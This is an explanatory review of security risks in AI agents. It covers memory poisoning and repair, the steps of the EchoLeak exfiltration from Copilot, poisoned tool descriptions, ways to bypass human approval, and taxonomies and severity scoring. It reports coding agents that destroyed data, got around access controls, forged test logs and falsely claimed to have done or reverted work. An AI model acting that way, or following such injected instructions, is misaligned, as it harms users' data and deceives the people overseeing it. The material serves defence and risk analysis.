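Closing the entry point leaves the stored content in place, so somebody has to repair the memory as well. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their poisoned memories. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep every genuine memory they were supposed to keep. Results depended heavily on the whole configuration. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, repair succeeded 93% of the time in the agent program OpenClaw and 24% of the time in Hermes.

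Recovery from poisoned memory works much better when the source of each entry is known. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures, and the best was to delete every entry from an untrusted source, which scored 0.64 on the paper's recovery measure. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, little better than doing nothing. Deleting by source still fails when a harmful instruction is inside a true memory from a trusted source, because removing the instruction also destroys the memory. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

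A compromise can also last because deleting the original note leaves behind everything the agent derived from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) describes a method that traces these dependencies, removes derived memories that have no independent support, and reruns the affected steps. On 150 test cases, the method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a repair guided by a language model. However, when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred more often after this method (26.6%) than after the model-guided repair (12.1%). The method also requires that someone has already identified the faulty memory and that the agent has logged which memories it used at each step.

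Repairing the agent's memory does not undo a payment or an email it has already sent. The company can still try to recover the money or warn the people affected, but first it has to know which actions the poisoned note influenced. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that the vast majority of systems provide no way to identify those actions.

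## How do tools and outputs turn a hijacked agent into data theft or damage?

A hijacked model can only produce text. The supplier list leaves the company when the messaging tool sends that text, or when another program loads a link or runs code that the model wrote. How much a hijacked agent can steal or break therefore depends on the tools it can call and on what other software does with its output.

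### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The office assistant has all three, and most of its usefulness comes from combining them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. The rule therefore also covers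 damage in which no data leaves the company.

If the office assistant reads email only from senders its user trusts, a stranger's instructions never reach the model, but the assistant can't answer new customers. If it reads every email but can't open private files or old messages, the model may obey the stranger but has nothing worth stealing. If it can read all of these but can write only to approved recipients, it may fetch the payroll file but can't send it to the stranger. The last two designs prevent data theft even when the model obeys a hostile email, so they don't depend on a low attack success rate.

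The rule counts properties within one session, so it does not cover a poisoned note that an agent saves to memory and can read in a later session with no outside input. Developers would have to treat saved notes as untrusted input to close this gap. Meta acknowledges that the rule also does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against milder results of injection such as misinformation in a reply.

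### Legitimate tools, wrong purposes

Tool misuse is the use of a legitimate tool in a way that causes harm. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to external tools and data. This one server met all three of Willison's conditions because it let an agent read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposals to change code). A hostile issue could therefore lead an agent to copy private material into a pull request.

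A tool for reading web pages can also send data out, because a browser requests a page by sending the page's address to a server, and that address can contain stolen text. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them to a malicious site through its own browser.

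Sometimes the agent picks the right tool but gives it the wrong parameters, the values that tell the tool what to act on. An attacker can supply a bad value, such as a false bank account number, but the model can also choose one unaided. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that a developer asked the coding agent Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the prices. The developer discovered this six months later from a bill for $2,400, when the setup should have cost about $30.

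A chain of individually harmless calls can also cause harm. The office assistant might look up salaries for a budget, copy them into a planning spreadsheet, and later share the spreadsheet with an outside consultant. A check that examines each call separately would detect nothing unusual. Microsoft's red team exploited such chains, in which "no individual step clearly warranted review but the compound outcome did". Several of its attacks began with an outside input and ended in data theft or the takeover of further systems, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent. For many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first had to learn the agent's tools or its rules for requesting approval, which they often did just by asking the agent.

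### Poisoned tool descriptions

The model reads each tool's description in its context, so whoever writes the description can give the model instructions. A weather tool's description might say that the tool needs a list of the user's files to work. Inspecting the tool's code would not reveal the attack, which is entirely in the description. Microsoft warns that a malicious MCP server can also override the behaviour of trusted servers connected to the same agent.

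Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, built a benchmark of 32 such attacks in six categories, including leaks of sensitive information, unauthorised messages and file tampering. In each case, the user makes a harmless request, and a tool's description presents the harmful action as part of using the tool. The researchers ran the agent in an isolated environment and counted an attack as successful only when they found physical evidence there, such as a new file or a server log entry. They ran every case five times on each of eight models.

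The attacks succeeded 99.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 98.0% on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89.7% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 72.3% on Qwen3 32B, the lowest rate. The agents also completed between 92% and almost 100% of the users' requests, so most users would have had little reason to investigate. Changing the description of a familiar tool succeeded more often (95.2%) than adding a new malicious tool (82.8%).

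All eight models were released before mid-2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The benchmark also counts listing the files on a desktop and deleting critical files as equal successes. Liu and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more diligently. Their evidence for this is thin, because Qwen3's low average comes from only two categories, and in the other four the attacks succeeded against it 81% to 98% of the time.

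The researchers also tried a filter based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content. The success rate fell to 84.4% on GPT-4o but rose to 99.8% on Gemini. Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter interfered with Gemini's own refusals, but a rise of 1.8 points would be about three runs in 160, which could easily be chance. The test indicates that the filter offered little protection, which is unsurprising because the harmful instruction looked like an ordinary technical requirement.

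Some agents running on DeepSeek and Claude models carried out the attack, noticed that the result conflicted with the user's goal, and tried to undo it. Undoing it could restore a deleted file but couldn't retrieve data already sent to an attacker. Microsoft recommends treating tool descriptions as code. A company would scan each description for hidden instructions before installing the tool, then lock the approved version so that the supplier can't change the text unnoticed.

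### Output as a way out

Limiting an agent's tools doesn't prevent every data leak, because other programs act on its output. If the office assistant's answer contains a link, the link's address can include a line from the payroll file, and clicking it sends that line to the linked site. An image is worse because many programs load images automatically, so a chat window can send the data just by displaying the answer, without any click or tool call.

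Output can also spread an attack. If the assistant quotes a hostile email in a message to a colleague, the colleague's assistant may read the instructions in it. The code an agent writes can also expose whoever runs it to attack. In a case Al Hasan and Biswas describe, nobody had attacked the agent, but it presented code as ready for production that contained 16 high-severity SQL injection flaws, which let outsiders slip commands into a database.

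### EchoLeak: from an email to a leaking image

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Security's account of the flaw.

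The attack let an outsider question Copilot through its input and receive the answer through its output, even though only employees could use Copilot and it could not send email.

| Component | What happened | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | An email arrived whose instructions seemed to be for its human reader and never mentioned AI | A classifier that looks for prompt injection |
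| Retrieval from memory and files | The email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot retrieved it for many different questions | Nothing kept outside email apart from internal documents |
| The model | It chose the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address | Nothing stopped an outsider's text from directing the use of internal data |
| Output generation | The answer included an image at that address | A filter that removed outside links but missed an alternative way of writing them |
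| The user's browser | It loaded the image through a Microsoft Teams service, which passed the request to the attacker's server | A list of sites from which the page could load images |

The researchers reached this version in stages. The first version used a link that the victim had to click. Replacing the link with an image removed the need to click, but the browser blocked images from unknown sites. The researchers then found a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, that would fetch the address for them, but only after the victim accepted an invitation. The Teams service did not require this. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not name the source.

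The final version of the attack was zero-click, but the email did nothing until an employee asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it. The attackers made the email cover topics such as staff onboarding and leave, so that an ordinary question was likely to retrieve it.

Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the conversation so far and any files it had retrieved, but there is no evidence that anything did. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to the company, nobody had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstrated attack path (the ordered steps from an attacker's entry point to a harm), not a known case of harm.

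Willison lists data theft exploits that researchers reported against more than a dozen products or features before the EchoLeak attack, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore overstates the attack's novelty by calling it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or severely limited what data could leave.

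Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some tasks. Most of these changes remove routes the attack used, but they don't enable the model to distinguish an outsider's instructions from its user's. Reddy and Gujral warn that attackers could disguise instructions in other formats. They recommend labelling text by origin, restricting what outside text can reach, and checking output as strictly as input.

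### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, gave it 7.5 (high), as Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows. Both used CVSS version 3.1, which rates a flaw on eight metrics, and they agreed on six. Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, and without an account or any action by the user. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality would be high and that the service would stay available.

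Microsoft and NVD's analysts disagreed about scope and integrity. Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the security boundary of the flawed component and could alter data to a small degree. According to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the analysts could not identify any security boundary that the attack crossed or any effect on integrity.

The analysts may have had too little information. The public entry described the flaw in one sentence, and the change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that their analysis of 10 July cited only Microsoft's advisory. A link to the discoverers' account was added on 4 August. That account describes how an outsider could use an email to exploit internal files and dictate part of Copilot's answer, which gives some support to Microsoft's ratings on both metrics. Whether the files count as outside Copilot's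 boundary is still debatable, because Copilot had permission to read them.

A third assessment used a different scheme. In a June 2025 entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation but judged the attack automatable and its technical impact "total". CISA also classified EchoLeak as a weakness in which one component's output harms another component that uses it.

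### Getting past human approval

Nobody was asked to approve the EchoLeak leak, because displaying an answer doesn't normally require approval. Sending a message or making a payment often does. Meta's rule relies on such approval when an agent needs all three properties, but Microsoft found that its red team exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Microsoft describes the frequency as very high but publishes no counts.

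One method the testers used was consent fatigue, in which a person receives so many requests that they start approving them without reading them. Another exploited agents in which the model decides whether an action needs approval, since an attacker who can influence the model can also influence that decision. The testers also split a harmful task into small steps, none of which seemed to need review.

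Even a careful person may approve the wrong action if the hijacked agent writes the approval request. The office assistant could describe sending the payroll file as "sharing the requested document". Microsoft therefore recommends that software generate the request's summary from the actual tool calls, and that fixed rules decide when approval is needed. It also advises splitting combined actions into parts before showing them, watching for unusual numbers of requests, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or have a large blast radius (everything a compromised agent can reach or change).

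Some products let users allow an agent to act without their approval. The security firm Manifold rates a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant as high severity by default, but critical for users who have enabled a mode called "Act without asking" (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse its tools without an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists both hostile input and errors that compound over many steps as causes of harmful actions. The largest body of evidence of such misuse comes from coding assistants, whose users often report failures publicly.

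Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 user reports from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed the reports to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. The researchers sorted these failures into a taxonomy of 33 risk types, which also draws on 185 academic papers. The most frequent types in the reports are listed below. One incident can belong to several types.

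| Failure type | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroying code, data or files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as test logs | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting flawed work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
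| Exposing secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

False reports make the other failures worse because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. In one incident, a developer told an agent to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. Al Hasan and Biswas call such claims "deception", but they mean the pattern of output, not an intention to deceive.

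Misconfigured tools and other software contributed to 134 incidents. Agents can also leak data without an attacker, through the same channels an attacker would use. An agent investigating an authorisation error searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some, and put them in a web request, which left production secrets in an outside service's logs. The leak didn't require untrusted content, so an agent limited to the other two properties in Meta's rule could have caused it too.

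The researchers graded severity from 1 to 5. They rated 150 incidents critical and 176 high, together nearly 60% of the total, and the other 221 medium or lower. Systems malfunctioned in 411 incidents, users lost data in 170, security breaches occurred in 101, and someone lost money in 48.

Their scale was inspired by CVSS, but it measures the damage done and the effort needed to repair it. The $2,400 cloud bill counts as critical on this scale. That incident would get no CVSS score, because no software flaw caused it and CVSS excludes financial losses. A "critical" coding incident is therefore not comparable to a "critical" flaw such as EchoLeak.

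The 60% figure also doesn't mean that most coding agent failures are severe, because people are more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy edit. The dataset contains no successful sessions either, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. This weakens the study's conclusion that risk rises directly with an agent's autonomy. Bug fixing and system setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also be the tasks that developers delegate most often. Al Hasan and Biswas concede elsewhere in the paper that their figures can't be used to compare the risk of different tasks.

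Their practical recommendations depend less on exact rates. They want agents to check the current state of a project before major changes, work with permissions suited to the task, and support claims of success with records such as command logs. They also propose saving restore points before risky operations, which would have preserved the 3,421 lines of working code that one agent deleted during an eight-hour session.

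## How do published taxonomies link components to harms?

Researchers and companies have published taxonomies that link weak components to harms. Engineers need these links to work out what harm a weak component could cause, and investigators need them to find which component to fix after a harm occurs. But the taxonomies record the links so differently that the same incident can look quite different in each.

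Suppose that in March the stranger emails the office assistant a false procedure, which is to include the supplier list in replies about payments, and the assistant saves it to memory. In April the stranger writes again with an ordinary question about a payment. The assistant retrieves the procedure, finds the list with its file-search tool and attaches the list to its reply. The confidential list thus reaches an outsider through the inbox, the model, the memory and two tools.

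### A grid of components and impact levels

Ghosh and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, sort risks into a grid. The columns show where a risk arises and the rows show its impact. These are the main cells:

| Impact | Tools | Model | Memory and storage | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wrong tool or parameters; tool misuse; unverified tools | Prompt injection; jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety rules); hallucinated or biased output | Manipulated reasoning traces | Flow manipulation and denial of service; unfinished or inefficient actions |
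| Medium | None | Exposure of personal or confidential data; critical bias and content risks | Memory leaks; memory poisoning | Agent misalignment; agent deception |
| High | Tool chaining | Self-learning; agent deception or manipulation | Database compromise; compromise of company data | Privilege compromise; one compromised agent in a chain; collusion between agents |

Someone responsible for an agent's memory can read down one column and see which risks to worry about most. The grid is much less useful for following an incident. The March email is a low-impact prompt injection, the saved note is medium-impact memory poisoning, and the file search is low-impact tool misuse. The loss of the list is either a medium-impact exposure of confidential data or a high-impact compromise of company data. The grid doesn't connect these cells, so it shows neither the order of events nor a single impact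 level for the incident, even though Ghosh and colleagues argue in the same paper that system-level risk is composed of component risks, which can amplify one another.

The low rating for prompt injection makes sense only if it covers the first step of an attack and not what follows. EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3 out of 10, began with an injected email. Some other ratings are also puzzling. For example, agent deception has a medium impact in the system column but a high one in the model column. Ghosh and colleagues say they prioritise risks by exploitability as well as impact, but the grid has no axis for exploitability. They derived the levels from what companies need to deploy agents at scale, a basis that would be hard to apply to a new risk.

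### From entry points to attackers' goals

*SoK* maps eight entry points to seven attacker goals: stealing data, subverting the agent's integrity or safety rules, gaining privileges, wasting resources, committing fraud, establishing persistence and compromising the supply chain. It also lists each entry point's usual preconditions, common attack paths, and the places where the attacker's influence persists. For example, an attacker can target memory only if they can get the agent to write to it, and can use the attack to steal data, subvert the agent's integrity or establish persistence.

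The map contains 23 of the 56 possible links between entry points and goals. Every entry point leads to at least two goals, and five of the eight can lead to data theft. Fraud is the only goal with a single entry point, which is the agent's connections to outside services such as payments and cloud accounts.

*SoK* also divides the goals into enablers, which give the attacker more leverage, and outcomes, which do the damage. Persistence, higher privileges and supply-chain compromise are enablers. Data theft, wasted resources and fraud are outcomes, and integrity subversion can be either. Under this scheme, the office incident has two entry points (outside content, then memory), with persistence as the enabler and data theft as the outcome. This describes the incident much more accurately than a set of unconnected cells does.

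The five standard attack paths in *SoK* fit the incident less well. The closest path runs from outside content through the model to a tool. It allows for a delay of hours or days between the injection and its trigger, but it has no step for memory. The map instead associates memory attacks with a pivot from one tool to another and a hop between agents, neither of which describes the April email.

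More importantly, classifying incidents by the attacker's goal leaves out the harm to the victim. Stealing a list of stationery suppliers and stealing payroll data both count as data theft, despite the difference in harm. If the assistant had attached the list by mistake, there would be no attacker's goal to record.

### Source, failure mode and harm

*Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, labels each risk by where it came from, how the agent failed, and what harm resulted. The laboratory uses these labels to train models that review everything an agent did during a task and diagnose what went wrong. The taxonomy has 8 sources, 11 failure modes and 10 harms. It covers accidents as well as attacks. The sources include the agent's own faulty reasoning, and the harms include losses from an agent doing its job badly.

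The paper criticises earlier taxonomies as flat because they list prompt injection beside unauthorised access, although the first is a source of risk and the second comes later in the causal chain. The criticism is fair, but the boundaries are harder to draw than it suggests. The paper's introduction treats unauthorised access as a harm, while a later section treats it as agent behaviour, which would make it a failure mode. The failure mode "unauthorized information disclosure" is also hard to distinguish from the privacy harm it causes.

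These labels describe the office incident as an indirect prompt injection that led to improper tool use and then to a privacy and confidentiality harm. The description is readable and, unlike the attacker's goal, includes what the company lost. But it omits the agent's memory, because none of the four groups of sources (user input, observations of the environment, outside tools and the agent's internal failures) covers stored notes. An engineer who worked only from these labels might improve the email filter and leave the poisoned note in place.

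### Singapore's chain from element to hazard

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there. Each risk is a chain from an element of the system, through a failure mode, to a hazard. An element can be a component such as memory, a design choice such as access controls, or a capability such as making payments. There are three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, someone manipulates it from outside, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The nine hazards range from data breaches to the spread of false information. Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" to mean the resulting impact, whereas safety engineers use it to mean a potential source of harm.

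They include capabilities because a list of tools quickly goes out of date and a single tool can allow many different actions. A company writes down each risk its agent's elements create, scores the impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 for that agent, and sets aside risks below its thresholds.

In one worked example, a hypothetical research agent starts with 38 risks. The company sets thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks, including prompt injection through malicious websites, which scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The company then has to adopt or adapt 17 controls for the remaining risks. A hypothetical coding agent keeps 25 of its 48 risks, partly because its company chose a lower threshold for likelihood.

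The last step of the chain, which names the resulting hazards, is the weakest. For injection through websites, Khoo and colleagues list "all" hazards, both safety and security. That is accurate, since a hijacked agent can do whatever its permissions allow, but it doesn't help a company work out which harm to expect. They describe their division into safety and security hazards as a heuristic for finding risks, not a strict taxonomy. They also warn that some chains make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions, and suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support.

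### Microsoft's failure modes and effects

The 2025 white paper by Bryan and colleagues applies failure modes and effects analysis, a method from hardware safety, to agents. It lists 27 failure modes and sorts them by whether they concern safety or security and whether they are new with agents or already existed in other AI systems. It defines eight effects: agent misalignment, abuse of the agent's actions, denial of service, incorrect decisions, loss of user trust, impact outside the intended environment, harm to users, and loss of knowledge.

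The links between modes and effects are surprisingly uninformative. All six new security modes list the same six effects, whether an attacker has compromised one agent or added ten malicious agents to outvote the others. The effects listed for the new safety modes are more specific. For example, a company that hands its financial records over to agents may lose the knowledge it needs to keep them itself, and then make bad decisions. The paper files memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection, the two attacks combined in the office incident, under existing modes. It gives descriptions and sample scenarios for both but doesn't list their effects.

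Microsoft added seven failure modes in June 2026:

- agentic supply chain compromise
- goal hijacking
- inter-agent trust escalation
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer
- session context contamination
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of the agent's capabilities or architecture

The 2025 edition was mostly a forecast based on interviews and early experience, while the additions also draw on a year of tests against deployed agents. In a supply chain compromise, an attacker tampers with something the agent takes from a third party, such as a plugin or a prompt template. The attacker can do this with plain-language instructions alone, without changing any program. In trust escalation, a compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check the claim.

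The last mode on the list is a consequence that can also lead to further attacks. If an agent reveals its tools or approval rules, an attacker can use that information to plan the next attack, as Microsoft's own testers did. A chatbot that reveals its system prompt mostly damages its developer's reputation.

### OWASP's ranked lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten lists of security risks, published one for agents in December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the first five entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution. Memory poisoning is sixth. OWASP (2025) links the entries to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking and a case involving Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, for tool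 misuse.

In August, OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its separate list for LLM applications in general. The order below combines details from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and the security company ReversingLabs. OWASP doesn't sort its categories by type, but the last column indicates how varied they are.

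| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Attack method |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Harm |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Design weakness |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Entry point |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Attack method |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Design weakness |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Harmful output |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Disclosure |
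| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Weakness in document retrieval |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Failure to check output before passing it on |

Excessive agency means an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The office incident fits all top three categories because an injection started it, the assistant could send files outside the company without asking, and confidential information leaked.

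Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that practitioners' consensus counted for three quarters of the ranking and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents for one quarter. Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the overlap between categories may also contribute. EchoLeak, for example, used prompt injection to disclose information. A database that files incidents by their results would list it under information disclosure and so undercount injection.

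A rank mostly reflects how much practitioners worry about a category compared with the other nine, and is not a severity rating. A category can rank high because it is common, disastrous when it happens, or hard to prevent, and the rank alone doesn't show which. Ranks also don't show how far apart categories are, so third could be nearly as bad as first or far less serious. Excessive agency rose as developers gave models more tools, but that doesn't mean a typical case became more harmful. Improper output handling is now last, yet EchoLeak depended on an output filter that missed a link, and for a company whose agent displays images automatically, this category may matter more than the third.

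### Goal hijacking as cause and consequence

Almost every taxonomy classifies goal hijacking differently. In OWASP's list for agents, it is a risk that covers both the malicious content and the changed objective. In *SoK*, it is an impact of attacks on memory. Baek and colleagues classify it as a threat to the agent's goal and state, regardless of how the attacker got in. The nearest category in Microsoft's 2025 white paper was agent misalignment, which was classified as an effect, but the 2026 update made goal hijacking a failure mode.

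OWASP uses EchoLeak as its example of goal hijacking, but Copilot still answered the employee's question while it leaked data. The 2025 white paper lists a separate effect for such cases, abuse of the agent's actions, in which the agent keeps its original intent and the attacker adds another. A count of goal hijackings would therefore include EchoLeak under OWASP's scheme but could exclude it under the white paper's.

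Each of these placements is defensible because a hijacked goal is a middle step, caused by a hostile email, for example, and leading to a theft. A scheme that records only causes and consequences has to classify it as one or the other. *SoK* has the same difficulty with supply-chain compromise, which its map shows as both an entry point and an attacker's goal.

The links between components and harms are many-to-many because text from every source enters the model's context, where it can influence the use of any tool. An agent with five kinds of input and four tools that could do damage has up to 20 routes from an input to a harmful action, not counting any that pass through memory. An engineer therefore can't identify the likely harm from the entry point alone.

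Baek and colleagues deal with this by allowing several values in each part of a label. They write a threat as ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, where S is the set of surfaces it affects, B the trust boundaries involved, P the security properties it violates, and A the kinds of agent architecture in which researchers have tested it. For the office incident, S would contain planning, memory and tools, B the boundary between the agent and its environment, P the integrity of stored knowledge, the authorisation of actions, and confidentiality, and A single agents. The label captures nearly everything except the order of events, which Baek and colleagues deliberately leave out. It would be the same if a tool had leaked the list first and the assistant had saved the false procedure afterwards.

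Many-to-many links also make it hard to translate one taxonomy into another. *SoK* maps its entry points to OWASP's 2025 list and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, but describes the mapping as conceptual, not one-to-one. For example, OWASP's list had no category for agent memory, so *SoK* divides memory attacks between prompt injection and data poisoning.

### One class for each of 284 attacks

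*Agents of Chaos* puts each attack in exactly one class, based on its decisive causal mechanism, and records its target, activation, objective and impact in separate fields. The researchers screened 186 sources published up to July 2026, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks.

| Class | Attacks | Share of attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 24.65% | 21 |
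| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 20.07% | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 17.96% | 17 |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | 34 | 11.97% | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8.45% | 10 |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 19 | 6.69% | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 6.34% | 12 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 3.87% | 4 |

Assigning each attack to a single class takes detailed rules. The memory class applies only when the attack could not work without poisoned memory or retrieved documents. The April leak therefore belongs in that class. If the assistant had sent the list in March, right after reading the email, the attack would have been a prompt injection. Poisoned tool descriptions go into the tool class, even though they are also instructions that the model reads. Goal manipulation has only 11 attacks partly because the rules classify ordinary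 hijacking by injected instructions as prompt injection.

Even with these rules, the two people who coded the attacks sometimes disagreed. In one case, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour planted in advance) became active when the agent used a tool. One coder chose the tool class because the harmful behaviour appeared during tool use, while the other chose the backdoor class because the backdoor caused it. The final decision was the backdoor class, based on the cause.

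Before such disputes were settled, the two coders assigned the same class to 78.62% of the 159 attacks they could compare. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75. That is good agreement for such overlapping categories, but it covers only attacks that both coders had identified. They listed 367 different records between them, and only 164 appeared on both lists. Because they often disagreed about what counted as one attack, the total of 284 depends heavily on how the researchers later merged and split the records.

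The counts reflect what researchers have written about, and the paper warns against reading them as measures of prevalence or severity. The counts also omit most information about harm, because two attacks that differ only in objective or impact count as one. For example, an injection that steals the payroll and one that hides a meeting reminder could be a single entry.

The separate fields preserve some links a single class would lose. In 33 attacks, the attacker's content entered through a tool description and took effect when the agent selected or called a tool. In 10, it entered when the agent wrote to memory and took effect when the agent retrieved it, as in the office incident. Some other patterns are true by definition, such as all 18 multi-agent attacks spreading from one agent to another. Of the 70 attacks in the tool class, 52 aimed at an unauthorised action, a category that covers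 anything from a needless calendar entry to a fraudulent payment.

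## How is a severity score calculated for an agent?

Most security teams start with CVSS to rate a flaw's severity. FIRST designed CVSS for flaws in software, hardware and firmware. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on it by raising a flaw's CVSS score according to what the agent can do.

### Eleven judgments in CVSS

To get a base score in CVSS version 4.0, an analyst makes eleven judgments about a flaw, five of which concern how an attacker exploits it. The last column of the table shows the judgments for the office assistant, which follows instructions in a stranger's email and sends the stranger the supplier list.

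| Metric | What it records | Values | The supplier list attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network, since anyone can send an email |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get past security measures | Low, high | High if the email has to evade a filter, otherwise low |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control | None, present | Arguable |
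| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high | None |
| User interaction | What a person other than the attacker has to do | None, passive, active | Depends on how the user works with the assistant |

The other six judgments concern impact. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, first for the vulnerable system and then for any "subsequent" systems the attack also affects.

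The score comes from an expert ranking rather than a simple sum of these judgments. FIRST sorted 15 million possible combinations of metrics, including some optional ones, into 270 groups of similar severity, then ranked the groups using experts' comparisons. Experts also chose where to divide the ranking into low, medium, high and critical, so that the bands would match those of version 3. FIRST then spread the groups over the scores available in each band and added small adjustments for differences within a group. A score of 9.4 therefore shows how severe a flaw is relative to others, but doesn't measure the amount of damage.

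The base score assumes a reasonable worst case everywhere customers run the product, and that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Customers can lower the score if nobody has reported an attack. They can also replace any base judgment with one that fits their setup. For example, a company whose assistant can write only to approved recipients might lower the confidentiality impact. Analysts can record whether attackers could automate the attack and whether the system would recover by itself, but neither changes the score.

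### Two injections, 2.1 and 9.4

Two of OWASP's worked examples show how much the score for a prompt injection can vary. In both, the attacker uses the agent's public interface and doesn't need an account.

In the tool misuse example, the agent can run code and reach a company's internal development tools, and the attacker uses the agent to infect internal systems. All six impacts are high, and the base score is 9.4. In the goal manipulation example, the attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The attack has a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and doesn't affect anything outside the assistant. Its complexity is high because it has to avoid safety filters. The base score is 2.1.

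Most of the gap comes from what the two agents can do, so CVSS already accounts for some of an agent's capabilities before AIVSS adds anything.

### Judgments that are hard to make for agents

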